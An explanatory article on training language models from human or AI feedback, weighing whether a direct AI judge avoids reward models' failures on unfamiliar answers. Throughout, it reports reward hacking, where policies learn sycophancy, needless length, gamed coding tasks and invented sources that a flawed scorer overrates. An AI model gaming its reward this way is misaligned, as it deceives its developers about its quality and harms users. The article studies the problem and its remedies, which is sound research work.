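# Replacing human labellers with a stronger AI judge, and the out-of-distribution argument for it

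## Background: how a model is trained from judgements, and the argument in five premises

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but often fails to answer a plain question, so they train it further to make it an assistant. In many rounds of this later training, a judge compares or scores answers that the model has produced, and an algorithm then makes answers like the better ones more probable. People supply the judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and another model supplies them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

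In RLHF, developers normally fit a network called a reward model to a set of human judgements, then use it to score new answers from the model being trained. Training changes that model's answers, and once they no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned from, the scores can be misleading. One argument for AI feedback is that a capable general-purpose model would avoid this problem by reading each new answer and judging it afresh. Several parts of this argument can fail independently, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

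### From sampled answers to a reward model

The model being trained is usually called the policy, written π. For a prompt x, the policy gives every possible answer y a probability π(y | x). It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to the policy's probabilities, so running the same prompt twice usually produces two different answers.

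The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the classic recipe into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which teaches it to respond to questions. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the fine-tuned model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the fine-tuned model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that made this recipe standard, used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

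A comparison consists of a prompt, two answers, and a mark for the answer the labeller preferred. In the standard pipeline, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes it, both answers come from the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning will start from. Lambert points out that the comparison still counts when both answers are wrong or both are right, because the mark is relative.

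To turn such records into a scoring network, developers usually take a copy of the language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) once the network has read the whole answer. They fit the number with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Fitting the network means choosing weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the stored comparisons, where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not.

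The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a modelling assumption. Nobody observes the underlying scores, and one number per answer cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The most important point for the argument about AI feedback is that the loss averages only over the stored comparisons. No term in the loss refers to an answer very different from those in the comparisons, so how the network handles such an answer depends on how well it generalises.

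### Training the policy against a score

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on distance from π_ref, the initial policy, with a weight β that the developers choose. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures this distance as the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the current policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current one puts its probability on answers that the original would seldom have given. Implementations often subtract β times the logarithm above from each answer's score and use the result as the reward.

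This objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives. Up to a normalising constant, the best policy is

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The optimal policy is the starting policy with each answer's probability reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. If two answers were equally likely at the start, their scores differ by half a point, and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the other. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction, and does so just as strongly when the half point is an error of the reward model as when it reflects a better answer.

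The penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model was trained. As Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, without it the policy can drift to a region where the reward model gives high scores to poor or unnatural text. This is called reward hacking, where the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in whatever gives the score, without doing the task any better. However, a policy tied closely to its starting point has less room to improve, and some developers leave the penalty out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it, but both train on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so neither relies on a fitted reward model.

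A common algorithm for converting scores into changes to the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older algorithms trained a second network to predict the reward for each prompt, then compared the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

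Suppose four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update raises the probability of every token in the last two answers and lowers it in the first two, with a limit on how far one batch can move any token's probability. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the answers would not change the policy. After the update, the policy answers new prompts and the cycle repeats.

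Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8 the same advantages as scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, so a scorer's small inconsistencies on near-identical answers can affect training as much as a real gap in quality. Lambert describes a 2025 proposal to drop the division because it favours prompts on which the scores barely differ. Dropping it, however, weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one or two answers in the group succeed.

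### Why people left the loop

In principle, people could score each answer as the policy produces it, without a reward model, but the policy produces too many answers for this to be practical.

In the summarisation experiments of Lee and colleagues, the dataset of human preferences held 92,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning then made eight passes through a training set of about 117,000 Reddit posts in batches of 128, which comes to over 900,000 summaries and about 7,300 updates. Each update needs the scores for its own batch, and the model generates the next batch of summaries only after that update. If a team of labellers working day and night needed an hour per batch, the run would last ten months.

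Human labels are slow and costly to obtain. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. He describes vendors who deliver weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, with the workforce booked well ahead. An early post on his newsletter, Interconnects, gave the latency and limited bandwidth of bought data as reasons to try feedback from a computer.

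The reward model was the original solution to this problem. People label a manageable number of answers once, and a network trained on their labels scores answers in their place during the run, using a single pass per answer. AI feedback removes people from the labelling too, though at first it kept the reward model.

### Three arrangements

AI feedback in this sense began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that also named RLAIF. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without being evasive, and to do so without human labels for harm. Instead of collecting those labels, they wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, the model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten versions.

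The AI labelling came in the second stage. The fine-tuned model produced two answers to each of 182,831 prompts. A separate language model then read the conversation, one of sixteen principles and both answers, and was asked in a multiple-choice question which answer was less harmful. The probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label. Bai and colleagues combined these comparisons with 135,296 human ones about helpfulness and trained a single preference model (their term for a reward model) on all of them. The rest of the training was ordinary RLHF.

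So the AI labels went into a fixed dataset, and a preference model fitted to it gave the scores during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues list their motives as supervising AI with less human effort, making the training goals legible, and changing the objective without collecting new labels. These differ from the out-of-distribution argument, but one remark in their method section touches on it. They drew the answer pairs from the same model that reinforcement learning would start from, and suspected that this helps because the policy's answers then resemble the preference model's training data, "at least during early phases of RL".

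Lee and colleagues distinguished the two ways of using an AI labeller. In their "canonical RLAIF", a language model compares pairs of answers in advance. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, because the order can affect the result, and the two results are averaged into a soft label such as 60% to 40%. A reward model then learns from these labels, which makes this distilled AI feedback. Because the labeller isn't used during the reinforcement learning run, even a very large one may be affordable.

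Their alternative, direct AI feedback, has no reward model. During training, the labeller acts as a judge and is asked to rate each new answer from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. If the judge gives 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. The training code rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. Judging one answer at a time like this is called pointwise judging. A judge can also work pairwise, picking the better of two answers.

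| Arrangement | Labels collected before the run | What scores the policy's fresh answers | Judge calls during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels and a reward model | People compare stored answers | The reward model | None |
| Distilled AI feedback | A judge compares stored answers | The reward model | None |
| Direct AI feedback | None needed | The judge | At least one per answer, or per pair |

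A strong model can also teach without judging anything. In ordinary distillation, a teacher writes answers and the policy learns to reproduce them. On-policy distillation, a newer form, has the policy write the answer and then compares its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. Both methods train the policy towards what the teacher would have written. A judge only has to recognise the better answer, which Lambert calls far easier, for people and models alike, than producing a good one. Distillation needs neither a reward model nor a judge, so it is an alternative to all three arrangements.

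### The argument

When Lee and colleagues introduced direct AI feedback, they gave the core of the case in a few sentences. The reward model typically learns from answers that the initial policy produced. As training proceeds, the policy's answers become increasingly out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data in that particular set of comparisons, and the reward model goes "stale". Fitting a new one at intervals would help but takes a lot of time. A general model that scores answers directly has no such dataset to go stale. With its unstated assumptions written out, the argument has five premises:

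1. Developers fit a reward model to a fixed sample of answers.
2. Training moves the policy off that sample, and there the reward model errs, in ways that training then rewards.
3. Developers cannot cheaply repair the reward model as the policy moves.
4. A capable judge stays accurate on the new answers, also under training pressure.
5. Developers can ask the judge often enough, at a bearable price and on dependable terms.

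The conclusion is that they should train the policy on the judge's verdicts directly.

Premise 1 only describes the standard pipeline. Premise 2 is stronger than it may seem, because it requires both policy drift, which is the change in the policy's answers as training proceeds, and errors that the policy can learn to exploit. If the reward model only became noisier on unfamiliar answers, training would slow down, but the errors would partly cancel over many answers. The damage comes from errors that consistently favour some kind of answer, because the policy will learn to produce more of that kind.

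The same distinction applies to the judge, and it makes premise 4 the most demanding of the five. A judge may score well on a fixed test set of unfamiliar answers, which is its static accuracy, and still have a blind spot that the policy reaches after thousands of updates. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, and bias is the kind of error that optimisation can exploit. The judge is also subject to the original problem, because it is itself a network trained on finite data. The hope is that this data was so much broader than a set of preference comparisons, and the judge's ability to reason about an answer before scoring it so much more general, that the policy's new answers stay within the judge's competence.

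Premise 3 is about cost, which determines whether premise 2 matters in practice. If a few thousand fresh labels at the right moment restore the reward model, its decay is a maintenance problem rather than a reason to abandon it. Premise 5 is about the cost of the judge. A reward model scores an answer in one pass on the developers' own machines. A judge may write pages of reasoning before scoring each answer in every group, and it may run on the servers of another company, which sets the price and can change the model.

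The argument is therefore comparative. It can succeed even if the judge is imperfect, provided the judge misleads the policy less than a reward model developed with the same money and effort would. It also concerns only what scores the fresh answers during the run, not where the labels came from. Distilled AI feedback replaces the human labellers but still uses a network fitted to a fixed sample, so premises 1 to 3 count against it as much as against RLHF. If the argument succeeds, it supports only direct AI feedback.

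## Why a learned reward model fails away from its training data

Premise 2 is the empirical claim that training moves the policy off the labelled sample and then rewards the reward model's errors there. Experiments support it, though less cleanly than its wording suggests, because a reward model can also overrate an answer for reasons unrelated to how far the policy has moved.

### Where the errors come from

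Almost every answer that a reward model scores is new to it. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) counts the possible texts as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. With the 32,000 tokens of the early LLaMA models, that makes about 10^450 texts of 100 tokens. Labellers see a tiny fraction of these, and many scoring functions fit their labels perfectly but score everything else differently. The paper calls every input outside the labelled set out-of-distribution. That usage is too broad here, since reward models rank many new answers correctly when those answers resemble labelled ones. It also hides the differences between three kinds of error that people often confuse.

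A reward model makes extrapolation errors on answers unlike any in its training comparisons. If labellers compared only summaries of 20 to 50 words, no label constrains the model's score for a 300-word summary. A model that learned "longer is better" from the short summaries will probably overrate the long one.

Coverage errors occur on answers that the starting policy produces too rarely for the labels to carry much information about them. Suppose one answer in a thousand cites an invented source. In a dataset of 33,000 pairs, about the number of prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons, about 66 pairs would contain such an answer. If labellers generally like citations, the reward model may learn to reward them without learning to penalise invented ones. More comparisons of the same kind would eventually correct this.

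Label errors are already in the training data. If labellers consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reward confidence over correctness too. Another 100,000 labels from the same people would only make the model reproduce that bias more exactly. Random errors, however, tend to average out because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer.

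Only extrapolation errors are out-of-distribution in the strict sense, and even there the boundary is a matter of degree. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers would eventually cover every answer. The same paper explains why even that much data may not cure both extrapolation and coverage errors. A network that cannot represent human preferences exactly has to compromise, and fitting it to the starting policy's answers gives the compromise that works best on those answers. The best compromise for a later policy's answers is usually different, and collecting more labels from the starting policy does not remove the difference. Statisticians call this covariate shift under a misspecified model.

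A toy experiment in the paper shows the effect. The "answers" were points in a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, far too small to capture the true reward everywhere. It ranked pairs from the starting policy well. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current pairs fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined.

### Why optimisation selects for errors

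A reward model that errs on rare answers sounds harmless, since rare answers are rare. The exact solution of the training objective shows why this reassurance fails. Write the learned reward as the true reward r plus an error e, with β again the weight of the KL penalty, and the optimal policy becomes, up to a normalising constant,

π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) + e(x, y)) / β) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(e(x, y) / β).

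The reward model's error affects the trained policy in the same way as quality does. An error that raises the reward of every answer to a prompt equally cancels out in the normalising constant, so only differences in error between answers matter. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also splits the reward into a true and a spurious part. It gives a two-point example in which the reward looks predictive on the preference data, but training on that reward lowers the share of acceptable answers.

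To see the size of the effect, suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's answers to some prompt are ordinary, with a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 0.1% are flawed and have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them 3. The optimal policy then depends on the penalty as follows.

| Penalty weight β | Flawed answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from the start |
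|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 74.9% | 2.50 | 0.25 | 4.6 |

Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 takes flawed answers from a small share of the output to more than half, while the learned reward, the only score available during training, more than doubles. The change is abrupt because training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by exp(2/β), which is 55 at β = 0.5 and 2,981 at β = 0.25. Flawed answers that start with a small share q and score Δ points above the rest reach half of the output when β is about Δ / log(1/q), which is 0.29 here. Because this threshold depends on the logarithm of q, a much rarer flaw lowers it less than one might expect. It would still be 0.14 if the flaw had started at one answer in a million.

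An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem. If developers drew pairs of answers at random from the starting policy, about one pair in 500 would contain a flawed answer and an ordinary one, so a reward model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 99.8%. An average error of zero does not help either, because overrating a rare bad answer can lead the policy to produce little else, while underrating a rare good one means the policy misses an improvement.

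*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows more generally, through theory and simulation, that the outcome depends far more on errors among the highest-reward answers than on errors among lower-reward ones. When the proxy was wrong about the highest-reward answers, performance looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but the win rate collapsed as the KL divergence grew. The table above shows the same pattern.

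Real training stops short of the optimum, and it can only find the reward model's errors by sampling them. In a run like Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, which sampled over 900,000 summaries, a flaw that occurs once in a thousand answers would appear about 900 times even if training never made it more common. Training strongly reinforces each appearance. Under GRPO, if seven answers in a group score 1 and a flawed one scores 3, the flawed answer's advantage is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A one-in-a-million flaw might appear once in the whole run. The policy mostly reaches such rare errors gradually, as policy drift and reward error reinforce each other. When answers slightly closer to the flaw score slightly better, each update makes even closer answers more likely.

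### The early evidence

The problem is older than RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a network learned to predict reward from the comparisons. Normally people kept providing comparisons while the agent trained. When the researchers instead collected them all at the beginning, the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback during training.

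This variant is better evidence for premise 2 than its age suggests. Its labels came from the game's real reward, so they contained no human bias, and the runs with early and continuing feedback used essentially the same number of labels. The runs differed in whose behaviour the labels described. However, the early clips came from untrained agents that moved at random. A language model can already write well when reinforcement learning starts, so its later answers should resemble its early ones much more closely.

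Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Measuring true quality throughout many training runs would have taken far too many human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people and defined its score as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

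They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues named this overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for constants that they fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold score followed

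best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's faults reduce that improvement. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very near the start, because its slope becomes infinite there.

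Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. At a given KL distance from the starting policy, runs with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their settings.

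Gao and colleagues' analysis of why the gold score falls bears directly on premise 2. If the proxy were the true score plus independent random noise, selecting answers with a high proxy score would select partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to the variance of each. If the two variances were equal, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of quality. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under their assumptions it would never fall. Since it did fall, noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. They attribute most of the fall to answers outside the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the data, and the proxy goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

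They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not measure it directly. The design does rule out label errors as the cause of the decline, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. For the same reason, as the paper acknowledges, the experiment leaves out any overoptimisation that arises in practice when labels don't match what people really want. The gold model is also a fitted network, so it may share some of the proxies' faults.

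### What work since 2025 adds

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The attainable gain is limited by how far the policy may move from its starting point or by how much the labels reveal, whichever is smaller. Moving further than the labels can guide the policy doesn't help. The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that distance and raises the attainable gain by about 41%.

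Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. In another test, they drew the labels at random, with probabilities set by the score difference, which reversed about a third of them. The rule still fitted well, which supports the distinction between random slips and systematic label errors. However, they trained no policies. The proxies only selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy, up to 8,192 per prompt.

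In the worked example, the policy got worse because one kind of answer spread, not because every answer became slightly worse. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found the same pattern in trained policies. Exploitative answers grew as a separate group until they made up 26% of outputs in an experiment on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 40% in one on length and 42% in one on gaming coding tasks. They were concentrated among high-reward answers, and above a reward of 0.85 they outnumbered genuine answers by 74 to 32 for sycophancy, 109 to 10 for length and 303 to 2 for coding. A cap on the reward cannot separate the two groups, because their rewards overlap.

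Watching for a fall in the gold score is also an unreliable way to detect exploitation, because the average true reward can improve throughout a run in which the policy is learning to exploit an error. *CriticHack* (2026), which trains robot policies against learned visual rewards, describes cases where the overall success rate rises while one type of failure becomes more common. The equivalent for a chatbot would be answering most questions better but inventing more sources.

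Static accuracy, the usual measure for comparing reward models, is also a weak guide to how well they train a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two different accuracy levels, there are reward models at those levels where the more accurate one improves the policy much more slowly. The slower model gives nearly equal scores to the starting policy's answers, so training has little signal to learn from. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can have this fault. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, since some of them help. A drop in accuracy on new answers is therefore not enough to establish premise 2.

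Removing the reward model does not by itself solve the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the stored comparisons without training a separate reward network. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate at high KL in much the same way as methods that use a reward model. Both kinds of method depend on a fixed set of comparisons, and a judge can help only by adding information that those comparisons lack.

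### Is drift really the main cause?

A sceptic could still doubt that distance from the training data is the main problem. If the reward model already misjudges ordinary answers, training can exploit the mistake without moving away from that data. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which are not unusual.

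*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case in a deployed product, the growing use of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The habit then spread to conversations without that personality, probably helped by later training on the model's own outputs. Such a model normally writes playful metaphors, so the reward seems to have been biased on familiar answers. But OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal", which could have been a fitted reward model or a prompted judge. If it was a judge, replacing reward models with judges would not have prevented this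 bias.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows that a policy can get worse early in a run, but it does not show, as a sceptic might argue, that this can happen without drift. During GRPO training on legal questions, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose and the logged KL divergence was still only 0.007. If that figure covered whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in the accuracy of sampled answers to about six percentage points, well short of the 17-point fall. The figure is more likely an average per token, as is common in GRPO software. In that case, the KL divergence over a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Chance may also have contributed to the fall, since there were only 84 examples.

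In theory, a policy could nevertheless exploit errors while staying close to its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. If one in a million of the starting policy's answers carried an error of 1,000 points, raising that share to one in a thousand would add a full point to the average reward at a KL of just 0.006 nats. The policy would be almost unchanged and no more useful. Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but those they found were so improbable that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL of over 13 nats and add only a few hundredths of a point to the average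 reward. Other reward models could still fail this way. Bounding the score rules out this failure but does not prevent ordinary error selection, which occurs in the worked example even though no score exceeds 3.

Experiments with correct labels are evidence against the sceptic's view. The Pong agents and the policies of Gao and colleagues went wrong although no label was biased, so label errors cannot be the only cause. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that when fresh labels are collected on the current policy's answers, overoptimisation shrinks from one round of retraining to the next, although the improvement levels off after about three rounds. If the labels were the only problem, new ones from the same source would change little.

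Results from best-of-n sampling support a weaker version of the objection. This method never changes the policy, so the proxy can only pick answers that the starting policy wrote, yet the gold score still peaked and then fell. A reward model can therefore fail badly on very rare answers from the same distribution as its training data. Much of what people call out-of-distribution failure may be errors on rare answers that the training data covered poorly and that selection or training then makes common.

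Errors on ordinary answers can also combine with errors far from the data. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers contain a needless apology, which lowers their true reward from 1 to 0.9, while the reward model scores them 1.2. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy apologises in 88% of its answers. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.33, and the average true reward falls from 0.95 to 0.91. A policy that only changes how often it gives each ordinary answer can do no worse than the worst of them. Serious damage begins when the policy can drift further in the direction of the bias, to answers with two apologies, then five, then little else.

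Premise 2 holds only in an amended form. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The worst overrating occurs where labels are scarce or absent, but some of it comes from the labels themselves. A judge never fitted to the comparisons does not inherit their gaps in coverage, but if it shares the labellers' preference for length or flattery, it will reward the same faults from the start of training.

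Developers can collect some fresh labels to find out whether the problem is drift or bad labels in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well it predicts preferences on the kind of answers it was trained on and on the optimised policy's answers. A large gap points to drift. If there is hardly any gap and users still complain, the training labels are more likely to be the problem, and careful experts should recheck a sample of them. The test should compare the optimised policy's answers with answers from the starting policy, because once most of the optimised policy's answers share a flaw, comparing them with each other will not expose it.

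## Repairing the reward model instead of replacing it

When a reward model fails because the policy has drifted, developers can repair it instead of replacing it with a judge. Premise 3 is that they cannot do this cheaply as the policy keeps drifting. The best-supported repair is to collect new labels, and AI feedback makes that cheap.

### Holding the policy back

The simplest remedy is to leave the reward model alone and keep the policy near its starting point, by using a heavier KL penalty or stopping training earlier. This also limits how much the policy can improve. If the scores of the starting policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimal policy at a KL divergence of K nats raises the average score by s · √(2K). A limit of 2 nats then allows a gain of two standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes 8 nats. Bai, Jones and colleagues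 (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic paper that preceded Constitutional AI, saw a similar square-root relation through much of their training and guessed that it might be an upper bound on the reward at a given KL.

The penalty also discourages good and bad changes alike. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that developers want the policy to change wherever they can be confident the new answers are better. They add that the labelled answers often come from another model, in which case staying close to the starting policy does not keep the new answers close to the labelled ones.

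To stop early, developers need to know when true quality peaks, but the reward model's own score keeps rising past that point. Bai and colleagues looked for a warning sign by splitting their comparisons in half, fitting a reward model to each half, training the policy against one model and scoring its answers with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Diverging scores only reveal errors that the two models do not share, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this method understates reward hacking because both models had the same pretraining data.

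### New labels on fresh answers

Bai and colleagues also updated the reward model. About once a week, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies, trained new reward models on the old and new comparisons together, and used those models to train new policies. They reasoned that the original data contained too few high-scoring answers, and that a policy trained for high scores would supply more. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

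To check that the gain did not come simply from more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings. They trained one policy's reward model on about 44,000 of the original comparisons, and the other's on an equally large set split evenly among original comparisons, comparisons involving answers that early reward models had selected, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. In the main runs, however, their ratings still failed to match the reward models' predictions.

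Lambert estimates that each human comparison costs a dollar or more, so the roughly 30,000 newer comparisons would cost at least $30,000. A large developer could afford that, but the delay is a greater obstacle.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that the benefit of repeated rounds levels off after about three, and also compared ways of running them. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the labellers and compared answers to 1,000 prompts per round. The best recipe trained each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a newer reward model. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every recipe.

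Refitting the reward model can make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study the loop in which the policy produces the data for the next reward model. In a small simulation with correct labels, the policy first approached the best answer and then drifted away from it, although the reward model kept receiving new data. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. The simulation kept only the 50 latest samples, whereas the best recipe in the iterated study kept all of them.

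The remedy adjusts an answer's score according to how it changes when the reward model is refitted on newer labels. If the score falls, the old score was probably too high, so the policy should favour similar answers less. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a version that used only successive reward models won 242 comparisons against ordinary iterated training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that also consulted the labeller when choosing answers did better, with 440 wins and 256 losses.

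In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) try to update the reward model without asking anyone for new labels. They sample ten answers to each prompt from the trained policy and group those with the same meaning. If the largest group holds at least half of the answers, they take its highest-scoring member as the winner and a random answer from another group as the loser. They then fit the reward model to these synthetic comparisons and the human ones, and train the policy again from the start.

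With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated labels and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human labels. However, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reimplemented the method and found that it beat standard PPO in only one of four settings.

The labelling rule may be one reason for this. Agreement among answers is a reasonable sign of correctness when the policy's errors are scattered, but reward hacking makes most answers share the same flaw, such as an invented source or a needless apology. The largest group of answers may then contain the flaw, and the rule will label it as preferred. The synthetic winners also averaged 510 characters against the losers' 449, so the new labels could strengthen a bias towards length.

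Among newer methods, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that the reward model keeps up as the policy changes, and *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) improves both models together. The first method needs no additional labels, but without them it cannot learn anything new about what people prefer.

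### Reweighting the old labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the original comparisons but changes how much each one counts when the reward model is refitted. With π for the current policy and π_ref for the starting policy that wrote the answers, a comparison between a winner y_w and a loser y_l gets the importance weight

w = [π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π_ref(y_w | x) · π_ref(y_l | x)].

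If training has made the winning answer three times as likely and the losing answer twice as likely, the comparison gets a weight of six. In expectation, the weighted loss on the old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on comparisons drawn from the current policy. This requires no new labels, because a labeller's preference between two given answers does not depend on which policy wrote them. The probability of the preference cancels out of the weight, so developers can compute the weight from the probabilities that the old and current policies assign to the answers.

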